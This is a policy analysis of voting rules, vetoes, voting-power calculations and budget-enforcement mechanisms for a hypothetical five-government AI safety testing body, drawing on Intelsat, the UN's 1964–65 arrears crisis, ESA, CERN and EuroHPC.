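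In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) finds that the consent-based order has been "surprisingly resilient" under repeated attack. He partly sympathizes with the argument that global problems need majority decisions, but calls it one-sided because it ignores the question of which level of government should decide. Moving a decision to an international body may solve a shared problem but take the decision away from the people it affects most. Krisch also worries that states that give up on formal treaties may turn to informal arrangements that a few powerful governments dominate.

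None of this scholarship justifies a general power to bind members by majority. Guzman himself recommends wider use of soft law, meaning standards that influence states without legally binding them. The legitimacy objection is much weaker for an annex than for the core of the agreement. A parliament that has approved a duty to test, a range for the threshold and a maximum payment has examined most of what matters, whereas one that has approved a power to regulate "AI safety" has examined very little.

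### When AI changes faster than the agreement

This answer is harder to defend for AI than for most subjects. A government that agrees in 2027 to let a majority choose tests for chatbots may find in 2030 that the same clause covers systems its economy and army depend on. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 operations to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time their treaty could take effect than such models were in 2025. An unchanged threshold could therefore restrict increasingly valuable models.

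The objection is sound, but it is not a reason to return to ratification for every change. A fixed definition would go out of date just as quickly, and Helfer notes that state-by-state amendment is poorly suited to fields where knowledge changes suddenly. It is better to limit the scope and duration of what a government commits to at once.

A narrow mandate limits what a majority can decide. If the agreement covers only tests of whether AI models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a majority cannot later add tests for political bias without a new ratification. It also cannot quickly add tests for a danger nobody foresaw, though an emergency power that lapses after 30 days would partly solve this problem.

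An expiry date limits how long a commitment lasts, but its effect depends on who must agree to a renewal. If renewal needs unanimity, every expiry date gives each member a veto and a chance to bargain for something unrelated. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, instead let a majority of its parties decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so governments would not get another chance to bargain over its renewal.

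Review conferences put less pressure on members to decide, and they can more easily end without a result. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015 and again in 2022. An AI agreement would need to give its review conference a specific question to answer and state what happens if the members cannot agree.

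The laboratory could set different expiry periods for different parts of its agreement. Each threshold might lapse after two years unless the same majority renewed it, so the Council would have to review it. The power to decide by majority on testing might lapse after six years for any member whose parliament had not renewed it. That member would no longer have to accept new tests and would lose its vote on them, but it could not stop the other four from continuing.

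## Choosing how votes are counted and how many are needed

The laboratory's draft clauses let "a majority" set budgets, tests and thresholds. A majority could mean three governments out of five, four out of five, or the governments that pay most of the budget. Each reading gives different members the power to pass or block a decision.

### What a higher threshold costs

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, sets out a method for choosing a voting rule by weighing quick decisions against protection from being outvoted. It distinguishes external costs, which are the losses a member expects from other people's decisions, from decision-making costs, which are the time and effort the member spends on taking part and reaching agreement.

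*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the book's sixth chapter, relates both costs to the number of members that must agree. External costs fall as that number rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, because a member can then veto anything that would harm it. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then steeply. If three votes out of five are enough, the others can turn to someone else when one member demands too much for its vote. If all five must agree, the others need that member's vote, so any member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs.

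Suppose one of the laboratory's governments estimates its own costs, in millions of dollars a year, for votes on the budget and for votes on inspectors' access to its companies' models:

| Governments that must agree | Bargaining and delay | Losses on budget votes | Budget total | Losses on access votes | Access total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 11 |
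| 5 of 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On these invented figures, the government should want four votes out of five for budgets and unanimity for access. Buchanan and Tullock likewise concluded that no single rule suits every subject. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights. Their example was rezoning land, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners.

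It is easy to underestimate delay in such a table. Buchanan and Tullock's decision-making costs include the lost value of bargains that people never make. For an AI body, that would include every month in which an outdated test stays in force. Consensus bodies seem to have particular trouble adopting new proposals. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) examined a sample of working papers from the Antarctic Treaty's meetings, which decide by consensus. The meetings adopted 80 per cent of the proposals that revised existing arrangements but only 38 per cent of the new ones. New proposals may also have been more contentious, so consensus may not explain the whole gap.

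*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), a small experiment with AI agents, shows both sides of the trade-off. Majority rule produced a change in 15 of 24 cases of conflict. Unanimity produced a change in only 2, but both changes benefited everyone. Across the full set of 18 games, unanimity also cut harmful exclusion, in which a deal leaves a player out at that player's expense, by about 42 percentage points. These results are in the direction Buchanan and Tullock would expect, though governments may bargain quite differently from language models.

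### When members know who will lose

The method works best when members cannot tell in advance who will be outvoted, but in an AI body they often can. A government that hosts three frontier developers knows that its companies will face most of the inspections, and a government that hosts none knows that its companies will not. The two would fill in the table differently, and no single threshold would be best for both.

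According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, Posner and Sykes expect groups of similar states to accept lower voting thresholds, because members have less to fear from each other. They expect the same of patient states, which can accept losing a vote for the sake of later gains. They think rich states tend to be more patient, so they predict lower thresholds in bodies made up only of rich states than in poor or mixed ones.

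If the laboratory's five governments were allies with similar AI industries, three votes out of five might therefore satisfy them. Adding a rival power would strengthen the case for a higher threshold but also make that threshold harder to reach.

Posner and Sykes (2014) conclude in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a good system than to the selfishness of great powers. Ordinary votes record how each member votes but not how much it cares, so a majority with little at stake can impose a heavy loss on a minority.

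Posner and Sykes's theoretical remedy is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote might cost $1 million, two $4 million and three $9 million. A member with a lot at stake could outbid several that hardly care, but the rising price would discourage it from doing so on every question. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. Members of an AI body could also object that $9 million is a far smaller sacrifice for a rich government than for a poor one.

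### What founders have chosen

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, identified 334 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found the original voting rules of 266. Of these, about 45 per cent chose majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes.

In Blake and Payton's statistical model, organisations with more founders were much less likely to choose unanimity. The chance was roughly even with about five founders, about a quarter with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. These figures exclude security and economic bodies and those with a major power among the founders. A focus on security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds were 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted votes, presumably because they need the members with the most money.

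A five-member laboratory that tests models for cyberattack skills is small and its work is close to security. Founders of similar bodies usually wanted a veto, so its founders would probably choose unanimity, and a drafter who proposes majority voting should expect to argue for it. The data are not evidence that majority voting would work badly there. Blake and Payton also recorded only one rule per organisation, the one its highest body used for ordinary business, so a body that decides most things by majority but its budget unanimously counts as a majority body.

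Many of these organisations rarely hold a formal vote, but the voting rule still matters because members can work out who would win one. Blake and Payton give the example of the Inter-American Development Bank, where most decisions are made by consensus but some loan proposals were withdrawn because they would have lost a vote.

### Equal votes, weighted votes and what the weights measure

States dispute how to weight votes whenever they set up a new body. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes rich states demanding more power because they contribute more money, and poor states appealing to the equality of sovereign states. For an AI body, the strongest practical argument for weighted votes is that the two or three governments whose companies build frontier models can refuse to join, and a body of 50 members with equal votes would achieve little without them.

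Once members accept weights, they have to agree on what to measure:

| Weights rest on | Where | What it could do in an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or contributions | World Bank, ITER | Gives control to those that pay |
| Size and openness of the economy | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Favours rich states, including some with no AI industry |
| Exports and imports | Commodity organisations | Could favour makers and buyers of AI chips |
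| Use of the service | Intelsat | Could reward governments that submit many models for testing |
| Negotiated numbers | Council of the EU before its current rule | Settles the founding dispute but reopens it when members join |

Weighting votes by computing capacity would give a government more votes for building more of what the body is supposed to control.

How a measure is calculated can shift voting power as much as the choice of measure. Intelsat, an international organisation that ran the first global communications satellite system, allocated votes by expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the count also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States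 began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

Tying votes to payments also puts poorer countries at a disadvantage. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, calculate that one per cent of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries hold about 70 per cent of the votes. The IMF softens its weights a little by sharing out about 5 per cent of all votes equally. Around 70 per cent of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7, the group of large rich democracies, while the UN shows no comparable pattern. Druschke and Nievas caution that this association may not be strictly causal. Still, the laboratory's smaller members could reasonably ask whether its largest payer could steer inspectors towards other countries' models.

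### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

A member with 8 per cent of the votes may have no influence. The Banzhaf index shows when this happens. It counts how often a member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one, then divides that count by the total for all members. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) calls the index one of the most popular measures of voting power and applies it to the IMF.

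Suppose the laboratory's five governments, A to E, pay 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of its budget and hold votes in the same proportions, and that a decision needs more than half the votes.

A wins if B, C or D joins it. A and E together have only 48 votes, so they lose. Without A, a winning group needs B, C and D, who together have 52 votes. Every group that wins with E would also win without it, so E is never necessary.

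The index is based on how many winning groups each member could make lose by leaving. A could do this in 12 groups, B, C and D in 4 each, and E in none. The total is 24, so A has 50 per cent of the power, B, C and D have 16.7 per cent each, and E has zero. B and D have the same influence, although B pays more than twice as much.

Now raise the threshold to 67 votes. Only nine groups can win, and all of them include A:

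- A with B and C, B and D, B and E, or C and D
- A with B, C and D; B, C and E; B, D and E; or C, D and E
- all five.

A is necessary in all nine, B in five, and C and D in three each. E is necessary only in the group of A, B and E, which has 73 votes with E and 65 without it. These counts add up to 21, and dividing each by 21 gives the shares in the fourth column below. In the last column, the threshold stays at more than half the votes, but three of the five governments must also agree.

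| Government | Share of payments and votes | Power: more than half needed | Power: 67 needed | Power: more than half, plus three governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| B | 25% | 16.7% | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| C | 15% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| D | 12% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| E | 8% | 0% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Winning groups, out of 32 possible | | 16 | 9 | 13 |

The bottom row shows how easily the body can act. Raising the threshold to 67 gives E a little more influence, but it almost halves the number of ways to pass a decision and gives A a veto. Also requiring a minimum number of governments to vote in favour gives E more influence than the higher threshold does, limits the body's ability to act less and leaves A without a veto. It is the better option for these five governments, although A might prefer the higher threshold.

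A small change in payments can also cause a large change in power. If E paid 11 per cent, and B, C and D each paid one percentage point less, then under the simple rule E would have the same power as each of them, 9.1 per cent. A's power would rise to 63.6 per cent, although A would pay no more. A founding agreement that updates its contribution scale every few years should therefore require the secretariat to recalculate the index each time.

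The negotiators who set the European Economic Community's 1958 voting rules made this mistake. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on these proposals, because every other member had an even number of votes. The largest losing group without Luxembourg had 10 votes, and Luxembourg could only bring it to 11.

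The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but governments do not vote that way. If A and B were close allies that always voted together, they would have 65 votes and decide every ordinary question, regardless of the power the table assigns to C and D. The index also leaves out threats to withdraw and the ability to persuade. A score of zero is still a serious warning, because no pattern of alliances can make E's vote change the result under the first rule.

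### Double majorities, chambers and falling thresholds

The best-known double majority is used in the Council of the EU, where a decision needs the support of 55 per cent of member states (at least 15 of the 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Together, the two thresholds prevent a few large countries from outvoting the rest, or many small countries from outvoting most of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against because both percentages are calculated from the whole membership.

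Under the EU's treaty, opponents can block a law if they include 13 states, or at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Without the four-state minimum, Germany, France and Italy, which have nearly half the EU's people, could together block any law. An AI body that gives a few members large voting weights could adopt a similar minimum.

A body can also divide its members into chambers that can each block a decision. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep seabed in international waters, has four chambers in its Council, including ones for the main consumers of the minerals, the main investors in seabed mining and developing countries. When consensus fails, a decision on substance needs two thirds of the Council, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. An AI body might have separate chambers for governments with frontier developers,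 governments that supply chips and governments that mainly use AI.

Chambers protect interests that would be outvoted in a single count, but a very small chamber gives a few members a veto. If a chamber for governments with frontier developers had only three members, two of them could block every decision. Chambers may not satisfy the strongest state either. The United States has not joined the Seabed Authority, and Forethought, in its overview of voting structures, tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting.

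ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, combines weighted voting with vetoes. The EU has about 45 per cent of the votes and each other member about 10 per cent. But the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments all need unanimity, so the EU, the largest contributor, cannot use its extra votes on the questions where members have most to lose. The IMF's 85 per cent requirement covers changes to members' quotas as well as amendments, and only the United States has enough votes to block these alone.

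Intelsat's early agreement made it harder for a holdout to block some decisions indefinitely. The United States was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent of the votes. On 14 important subjects, however, it also needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least one European government. If not enough members had agreed after 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these subjects, including the budget, contracts and launches.

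Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not stop it for good, and the United States still needed allies. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

Some online bodies lower the threshold continuously during a vote. On Polkadot, a blockchain network whose users vote on changes, the required majority and turnout fall over a 28-day voting period (*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, 2026). At the deadline a simple majority is enough, and any proposal that has not passed by then fails. In about 17 per cent of referendums, the weighted result differed from the result that one vote per account would have given.

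A voting threshold that falls over time suits decisions where delay does increasing harm, such as replacing a test that new models pass too easily. The laboratory could require four votes out of five for the first 30 days and three after that. But three members who already agree would have little reason to compromise, since they could wait for the lower threshold. Intelsat limited this problem by lowering the requirement for only some subjects and never removing it.

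### Two designs for advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would jointly control the project, with votes in proportion to equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what goals to train into the models or whether to deploy them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

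On ordinary decisions, the Banzhaf index gives the United States 100 per cent of the power and everyone else zero. Forethought openly accepts this in its note. It argues that the arrangement reflects American dominance in AI, that the likely alternative is a project the United States controls anyway, and that decisions will be faster if one member can make them alone. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, also finds that dictatorship takes the least time and effort to reach decisions, but adds that people must also weigh what the dictator may do to them.

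The allies have real influence on major decisions because at least six of the nine founders must agree, so any four can block a decision, however small their investments. The requirement for two-thirds of the votes protects them less reliably. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote with it. If only the founders' votes counted, the United States would hold 52 of 67, or 78 per cent, and would meet the requirement alone. A treaty based on this design should therefore specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total.

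It should also specify who decides that a question is major. If a simple majority decides this, the United States could classify a disputed deployment as routine and approve it alone.

The note also proposes ways to restrain the United States besides voting. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, which could be unlocked only with the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would matter more than the voting rule if the United States tried to take over the project. The note lists concentration of power among its main concerns about an international project.

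Intelsat's first terms were temporary, and its later agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent. Forethought's design would likewise replace its first terms within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. But by then the United States might need its partners much less than it did in the 1970s, so smaller founders would be unwise to accept weak voting rights now in the hope of better ones later.

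Scher and colleagues chose a different balance for their treaty to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would each hold a veto on its Executive Council, giving each country half the power and all the other parties none. The reasoning is that both countries are indispensable. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The treaty can also adapt faster if changes require the consent of fewer governments. The council could later admit other states with significant power over AI.

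Two vetoes are easier to manage than 20, but either country could still block decisions under the treaty to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or Taiwan. A deadlock would also make the treaty less safe over time, because an unchanged threshold would permit more capable models every year as training methods improve.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips, might demand their own vote before joining. Forethought's design makes all three founding members for this reason. Giving another country a veto would bring in a useful partner, but that country could then block decisions.

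### Voting on questions of fact

Some of the laboratory's votes will be about evidence as well as interests, such as whether a test reliably measures cyberattack skills. Requiring unanimity can work badly for such questions. The World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2015) cites Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's finding that juries may convict more innocent people when the verdict must be unanimous.

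Suppose five examiners must all agree before a model is released, and one of them has doubts. Her vote makes a difference only if the other four vote for release, and if they do, they have probably seen reassuring evidence, so she may set her doubts aside. If the others reason the same way, the group could release a model that several of them had doubts about. The examiners could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence before voting and recording doubts separately from their votes.

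O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, tested majority voting, unanimity and vetoes in a simulation. Three organisations used the same published rule to accept or reject electronic parts. Each had private, partly overlapping test records showing that the rule was wrong for some parts. When one organisation proposed a change to the rule, the other two judged it against their own records. The simulation contained a correct answer, so O'Hare could check whether each accepted change made the rule better or worse.

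Under majority voting, two organisations passed a change that harmed the third, because the change did not affect them. When two organisations wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, and the rule changed back and forth.

Requiring unanimity prevented neither error nor obstruction. When the records contained mistakes, an organisation that was wrong vetoed a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. In another case, the only change that all three organisations accepted broke as many decisions as it fixed. It fell in a gap in one organisation's records, so nobody had evidence against it.

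Vetoes also revealed private information. One participant made nine proposals, watched how another organisation voted, and estimated that organisation's private limit at 37, when the true figure was 38. A government that votes on test thresholds according to confidential results from its own companies' models could reveal those results in the same way.

O'Hare's simulation shows how each rule can fail, but not how often governments would fail in these ways. This is partly because he was not studying governments, which can negotiate, trade favours and remember who betrayed them. He was also developing an alternative to voting, in which a neutral body checks each change against fixed criteria.

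One variant resolved the conflicts by letting a veto stand only if an independent test house measured the disputed cases again and confirmed the objection. This required disclosing between 1 and 13 records. The simulation gave the test house the correct answers, whereas a real one would make mistakes. The laboratory could still require a government that claims a test misjudges its companies' models to submit the disputed results to an outside examiner. The objection would lapse if the examiner did not confirm it.

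## Making outvoted members pay their share of common costs

The voting rule determines whether the laboratory's budget passes, but the laboratory still has to collect the money. The two governments that opposed raising the budget from $50 million to $80 million each owe $16 million instead of $10 million. Whether they pay depends partly on how the founders handle five steps: fixing a scale of shares, setting a ceiling, voting on the budget, collecting the money and dealing with arrears.

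### From a scale of shares to a paid bill

Founders should agree on the scale of contributions before anyone knows which budgets they will oppose. The UN calculates each member's share from its national income, population and debt, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. Each member pays between 0.001 and 22 per cent of the regular budget, and the General Assembly revises the scale every three years. With a formula, a majority cannot simply load the costs onto the members it outvoted, and the body does not have to renegotiate every share each year.

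A ceiling can limit a member's percentage, the total budget or both. The UN's 22 per cent ceiling limits only the percentage, so if the Assembly doubled the budget, the largest payer's bill would double too. The laboratory's members would be safer with a limit set in money, adjusted for inflation so that the laboratory's budget does not shrink in real terms whenever they fail to agree on a new limit.

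A ceiling on each member's share protects the body as well as the payer if national parliaments accept it, because without one they may set their own limits and leave part of the assessed costs unpaid. In 1994 the US Congress capped American payments at 25 per cent of UN peacekeeping costs. The General Assembly's scale now assigns the United States 26.15 per cent, and the gap has added to American arrears, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

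Two thirds is a common threshold for budget votes. Forethought lists it for the World Health Organization and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But passing a budget does not necessarily oblige members to pay. At the Global Green Growth Institute, an international organisation based in Seoul, the council can pass a budget by majority if most of its larger contributors and most of its other members also agree. Even then, nobody has to pay, because the institute's founding agreement makes all contributions voluntary.

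The body also needs a fallback in case its members don't adopt a budget on time. If the EU has not adopted a budget by the start of the year, it can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. A similar rule would keep the laboratory open during a dispute and weaken the bargaining position of a minority blocking the new budget.

A governance body needs to set a due date for contributions, charge interest on late payments and keep a cash reserve. An industry body can collect compulsory levies from companies more easily than the laboratory can collect from governments. Payers need audited accounts and a right to get unspent money back.

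A UN rule required the organization to repay its members money it had never received. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the General Assembly overhauled the rule on 30 June 2026. If the laboratory had a similar rule, billed its members $50 million, received $40 million and cut its spending to match, it would have to treat the missing $10 million as a surplus and return it to them. A founding agreement should allow refunds only of money the body has received.

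Arrears rules should distinguish members that cannot pay from those that will not. According to the UN's record of practice, the Secretary-General names at each regular session the members whose arrears have reached the two-year threshold for losing their vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter. The General Assembly can let a member that could not pay keep its vote, and the United Nations reports that the Assembly's budget committee recommended this for four members in 2016.

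A UN General Assembly document (1968) records the Secretary-General's view that a member loses its vote under Article 19 without any decision by the Assembly. This protects the body because the penalty does not depend on a majority being willing to punish a powerful member. In 1964, however, the Assembly had found a way to avoid applying the rule.

### The UN peacekeeping crisis of 1964–65

The UN sent a force to the Middle East in 1956, after the Suez crisis, and another to the Congo in 1960. The General Assembly divided the costs among all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo.

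The Assembly appeared to have a strong case. Articles 17 and 18 of the Charter let two thirds of the members voting divide up expenses that all members must bear, and Article 19 takes away the vote of a member that defaults. The objectors replied that peacekeeping was not an ordinary expense and that decisions about it belonged to the Security Council, where both countries had a veto.

In July 1962 the International Court of Justice rejected these arguments in *Certain Expenses*, by nine votes to five. It saw no reason to limit "expenses" to routine administration. The Charter's drafters had written "administrative budgets" elsewhere in the same article and could have done so here if they had meant it. The Assembly had also included money for peace and security in its annual budgets from the start.

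The Court found that the Security Council's responsibility for peace was "primary", not exclusive. Only the Council could order coercive action, but neither force's operations amounted to that.

The Court also presumes that spending is within the UN's powers if it serves one of the organisation's purposes. Members may have to pay even if the wrong organ authorised the spending, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign. This is another reason to give the laboratory its own arbitration panel.

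The Assembly accepted the opinion, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. By late 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year threshold, and France was about to. The United States insisted that Article 19 applied and chose confrontation, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*.

Any vote would have forced the Assembly to decide whether the Soviet Union still had the right to vote, so when the session opened in December, the members agreed to proceed without voting. They filled seats on the Economic and Social Council and dealt with a report on Palestinian refugees by consensus, but put off most of the agenda.

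In February 1965 Albania's delegate tried to end the arrangement by demanding a roll-call vote on returning to normal business. According to the UN General Assembly's *1330th Plenary Meeting* (1965), the president replied that there was a consensus against reconsidering the decision not to vote. Albania's objection was evidence that there was no such consensus, and Albania challenged the ruling. The members then voted, but only on this procedural challenge, and backed the president.

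Support for applying Article 19 was meanwhile weakening. Canada and Britain backed away from it, and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, warned that an inflexible line could destroy the organisation. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* described two ways to retreat. The Assembly could vote not to apply Article 19, or resume business without voting on the question.

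On 1 September 1965, the members agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two forces and to cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions, according to the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965). The British delegate looked back on a "vast voteless wilderness". Albania said it would not contribute even voluntarily.

The United States attached a condition to its retreat. In August its new ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the UN committee handling the dispute that if other members could make exceptions to collective financial responsibility, the United States reserved the right to do the same for strong and compelling reasons. Rusk was blunter in private. Judd's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling the British ambassador that France and the Soviet Union should not be the only members free to choose what they paid for. His example was a costly trade and development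 programme that the United States might oppose.

The United States later used that freedom. According to Zoller (2017), in *The “Corporate Will” of the United Nations*, it began withholding funds in 1980 and until 1985 did so only for specific programmes and decisions. Congress then voted to cut the American share of the budget from 25 to 20 per cent unless the UN gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. The law-journal comment *Unnecessary UN-Bashing Should Stop* objected that such across-the-board cuts violated Article 17, and that even Goldberg's position, which concerned selective withholding, could not justify them.

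In 1986, the Assembly agreed that the committee reviewing the budget outline should continue to decide by consensus, which gave a large payer something close to a veto at that stage. Withholding had thus helped to change how members settled the budget, although the Assembly did not introduce weighted votes and the Charter's two-thirds rule stayed the same.

The episode shows that a duty to pay remains valid when a body fails to enforce it, but that powerful members start to treat it as negotiable. The UN still had a legal claim, and most members continued to pay. In 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it would clear its debts to the UN, including those for peacekeeping. But its earlier refusal had already given the United States a justification for withholding money too.

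The retreat may still have been the better choice. Taking away the Soviet vote might have driven a superpower out of the UN, and the penalty would have been mild anyway, since Article 19 does not affect votes in the Security Council. A drafter should choose a penalty that the other members would be willing to apply to the largest payer, because otherwise the threat will work only against small members.

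### UN arrears in 2026

In January 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The Spokesman-Review reported that the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, while the next-largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million. Venezuela had lost its vote in the General Assembly, but the United States had not. Article 19 of the UN Charter bases the threshold for losing a vote on each member's own yearly bill, so a large payer can owe far more before reaching it.

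The threshold seems to influence members. Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had brought their arrears below it by February, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States paid about $160 million that month, then $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping in September. The September payments removed the risk that the United States would lose its vote in 2027, according to a UN spokesperson cited in The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN*.

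The larger payment was slightly less than the American share of one year's regular budget. It left $1.31 billion unpaid, about 1.7 times that share. An American official had said that any payments would depend on continued UN reforms, so the United States may have had motives besides keeping its vote. Still, a member that fears only Article 19 has a reason to pay just enough to stay below the threshold.

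At the end of September the United States owed the United Nations $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1. India's delegate said that unpaid contributions to the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, as reported in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States owed about nine tenths of that $1.46 billion.

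Late payment does harm even when the money eventually arrives. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reported that the UN started the year with no cash reserves and had to limit its spending while it waited for the money. The new refund rule eased the shortage, but severe funding problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026).

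A two-year threshold would be too generous for the laboratory, because two governments could each withhold almost $32 million of the disputed contributions and still vote on the next budget. Suspending a member's vote once it owes a full year's contribution would halve that sum, and charging interest on late payments would make paying late less attractive than borrowing the money elsewhere.

### How two European science bodies limit what members owe

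All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) must help pay for a compulsory programme, which includes space science and the agency's basic activities. Under ESA's convention, every member must approve the programme's level of resources for five years, and they review it towards the end of the third year. Within that level, two thirds of all members can adopt the annual budget. An outvoted government must still pay, but no more than its share of a total it has already accepted.

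Members pay for the compulsory programme roughly in proportion to national income, and no member has to pay more than a quarter of the cost. A member whose arrears exceed its contribution for the current year loses its vote in the agency's council, unless two thirds of all members find that the cause was beyond the member's control.

This veto protects payers well, but it also lets one member hold down the multi-year funding level for everyone. The science programme received no significant increase for about 25 years before 2019, probably partly because of the veto, though many governments were also short of money.

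ESA puts most of its money into optional programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation, for which only the participating members pay. A member counts as a participant unless it declares within three months that it is not interested. Two thirds of the participants can then adopt the programme's annual budget, so a member that joins can be outvoted. If costs rise more than 20 per cent above the agreed sum, a participant may leave. Without this right, a government could have to keep paying for a programme that had become much more expensive than when it joined.

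CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives a majority more power. Two thirds of the members voting can approve the budget, and members don't have to agree unanimously on a multi-year ceiling first. Every three years, two thirds of all members also set the scale of contributions, which is based on national income. The same majority can cap the percentage that any member pays for a programme. Once set, a cap can be changed only if no member taking part in that programme votes against the change.

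CERN's cap therefore limits each member's share of the budget, but not the budget's total size. Large contributors still have influence outside the vote. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, pressed for savings, and CERN's members agreed to reduce their contributions even though they had recently approved an expensive new accelerator. The majority could legally have kept the budget unchanged.

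The laboratory could combine the two designs. Its founders might agree unanimously on a maximum budget for three years, let four of the five governments set each year's budget below it, and cap any member's share at a quarter. If they fail to agree on a new maximum, the old one should continue, adjusted for inflation, so that no government can close the laboratory by withholding its consent.

### Paying for European AI computing

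The EU shares the cost of supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, whose members include the EU, more than 30 countries and some private partners. The European Commission casts the EU's votes. On general administrative questions, the EU has half the votes, the countries divide the other half equally, and a decision needs 75 per cent. The EU can therefore block any of these decisions alone, but it needs the support of at least half the countries to pass one.

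For each of the largest supercomputers, each member's votes instead depend on how much it contributes to that machine. The EU pays up to half the cost, and the host country and any partners pay the rest. The partners also receive computing time in proportion to their contributions, so they get something that non-payers do not.

In January 2026 the Council of the EU extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running AI models. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. Private investors are expected to provide most of the rest. If the infrastructure cost €4 billion and the EU paid the full 17 per cent, the EU would contribute €680 million and the participating countries at least the same, leaving at most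 €2.64 billion for investors.

A government that opposes a gigafactory does not have to join the countries that support it. It may still pay indirectly, because every member state contributes to the budget that funds the EU's part. A country that provides 2 per cent of that budget would pay about €14 million of the €680 million, spread over several years.

The EU can enforce that indirect payment because it adopts its budget in stages. All governments must agree on its long-term spending limits, and every member state must approve the system of contributions under its own constitutional rules. The Council can then adopt its position on the annual budget by qualified majority, and the European Parliament must also agree. A state that pays late owes interest, and the Commission can take it to court. In 2014 Britain refused to pay a surprise bill of €2.1 billion by the deadline, but it got more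 time and paid in instalments the following year.

| Arrangement | Who approves the overall level | Who adopts the yearly budget | Must an opponent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | No separate ceiling on the total | Two thirds of members voting | Yes |
| ESA compulsory programme | All members | Two thirds of all members | Yes, within the agreed level |
| ESA optional programme | Participants | Two thirds of participants | Only if it joined |
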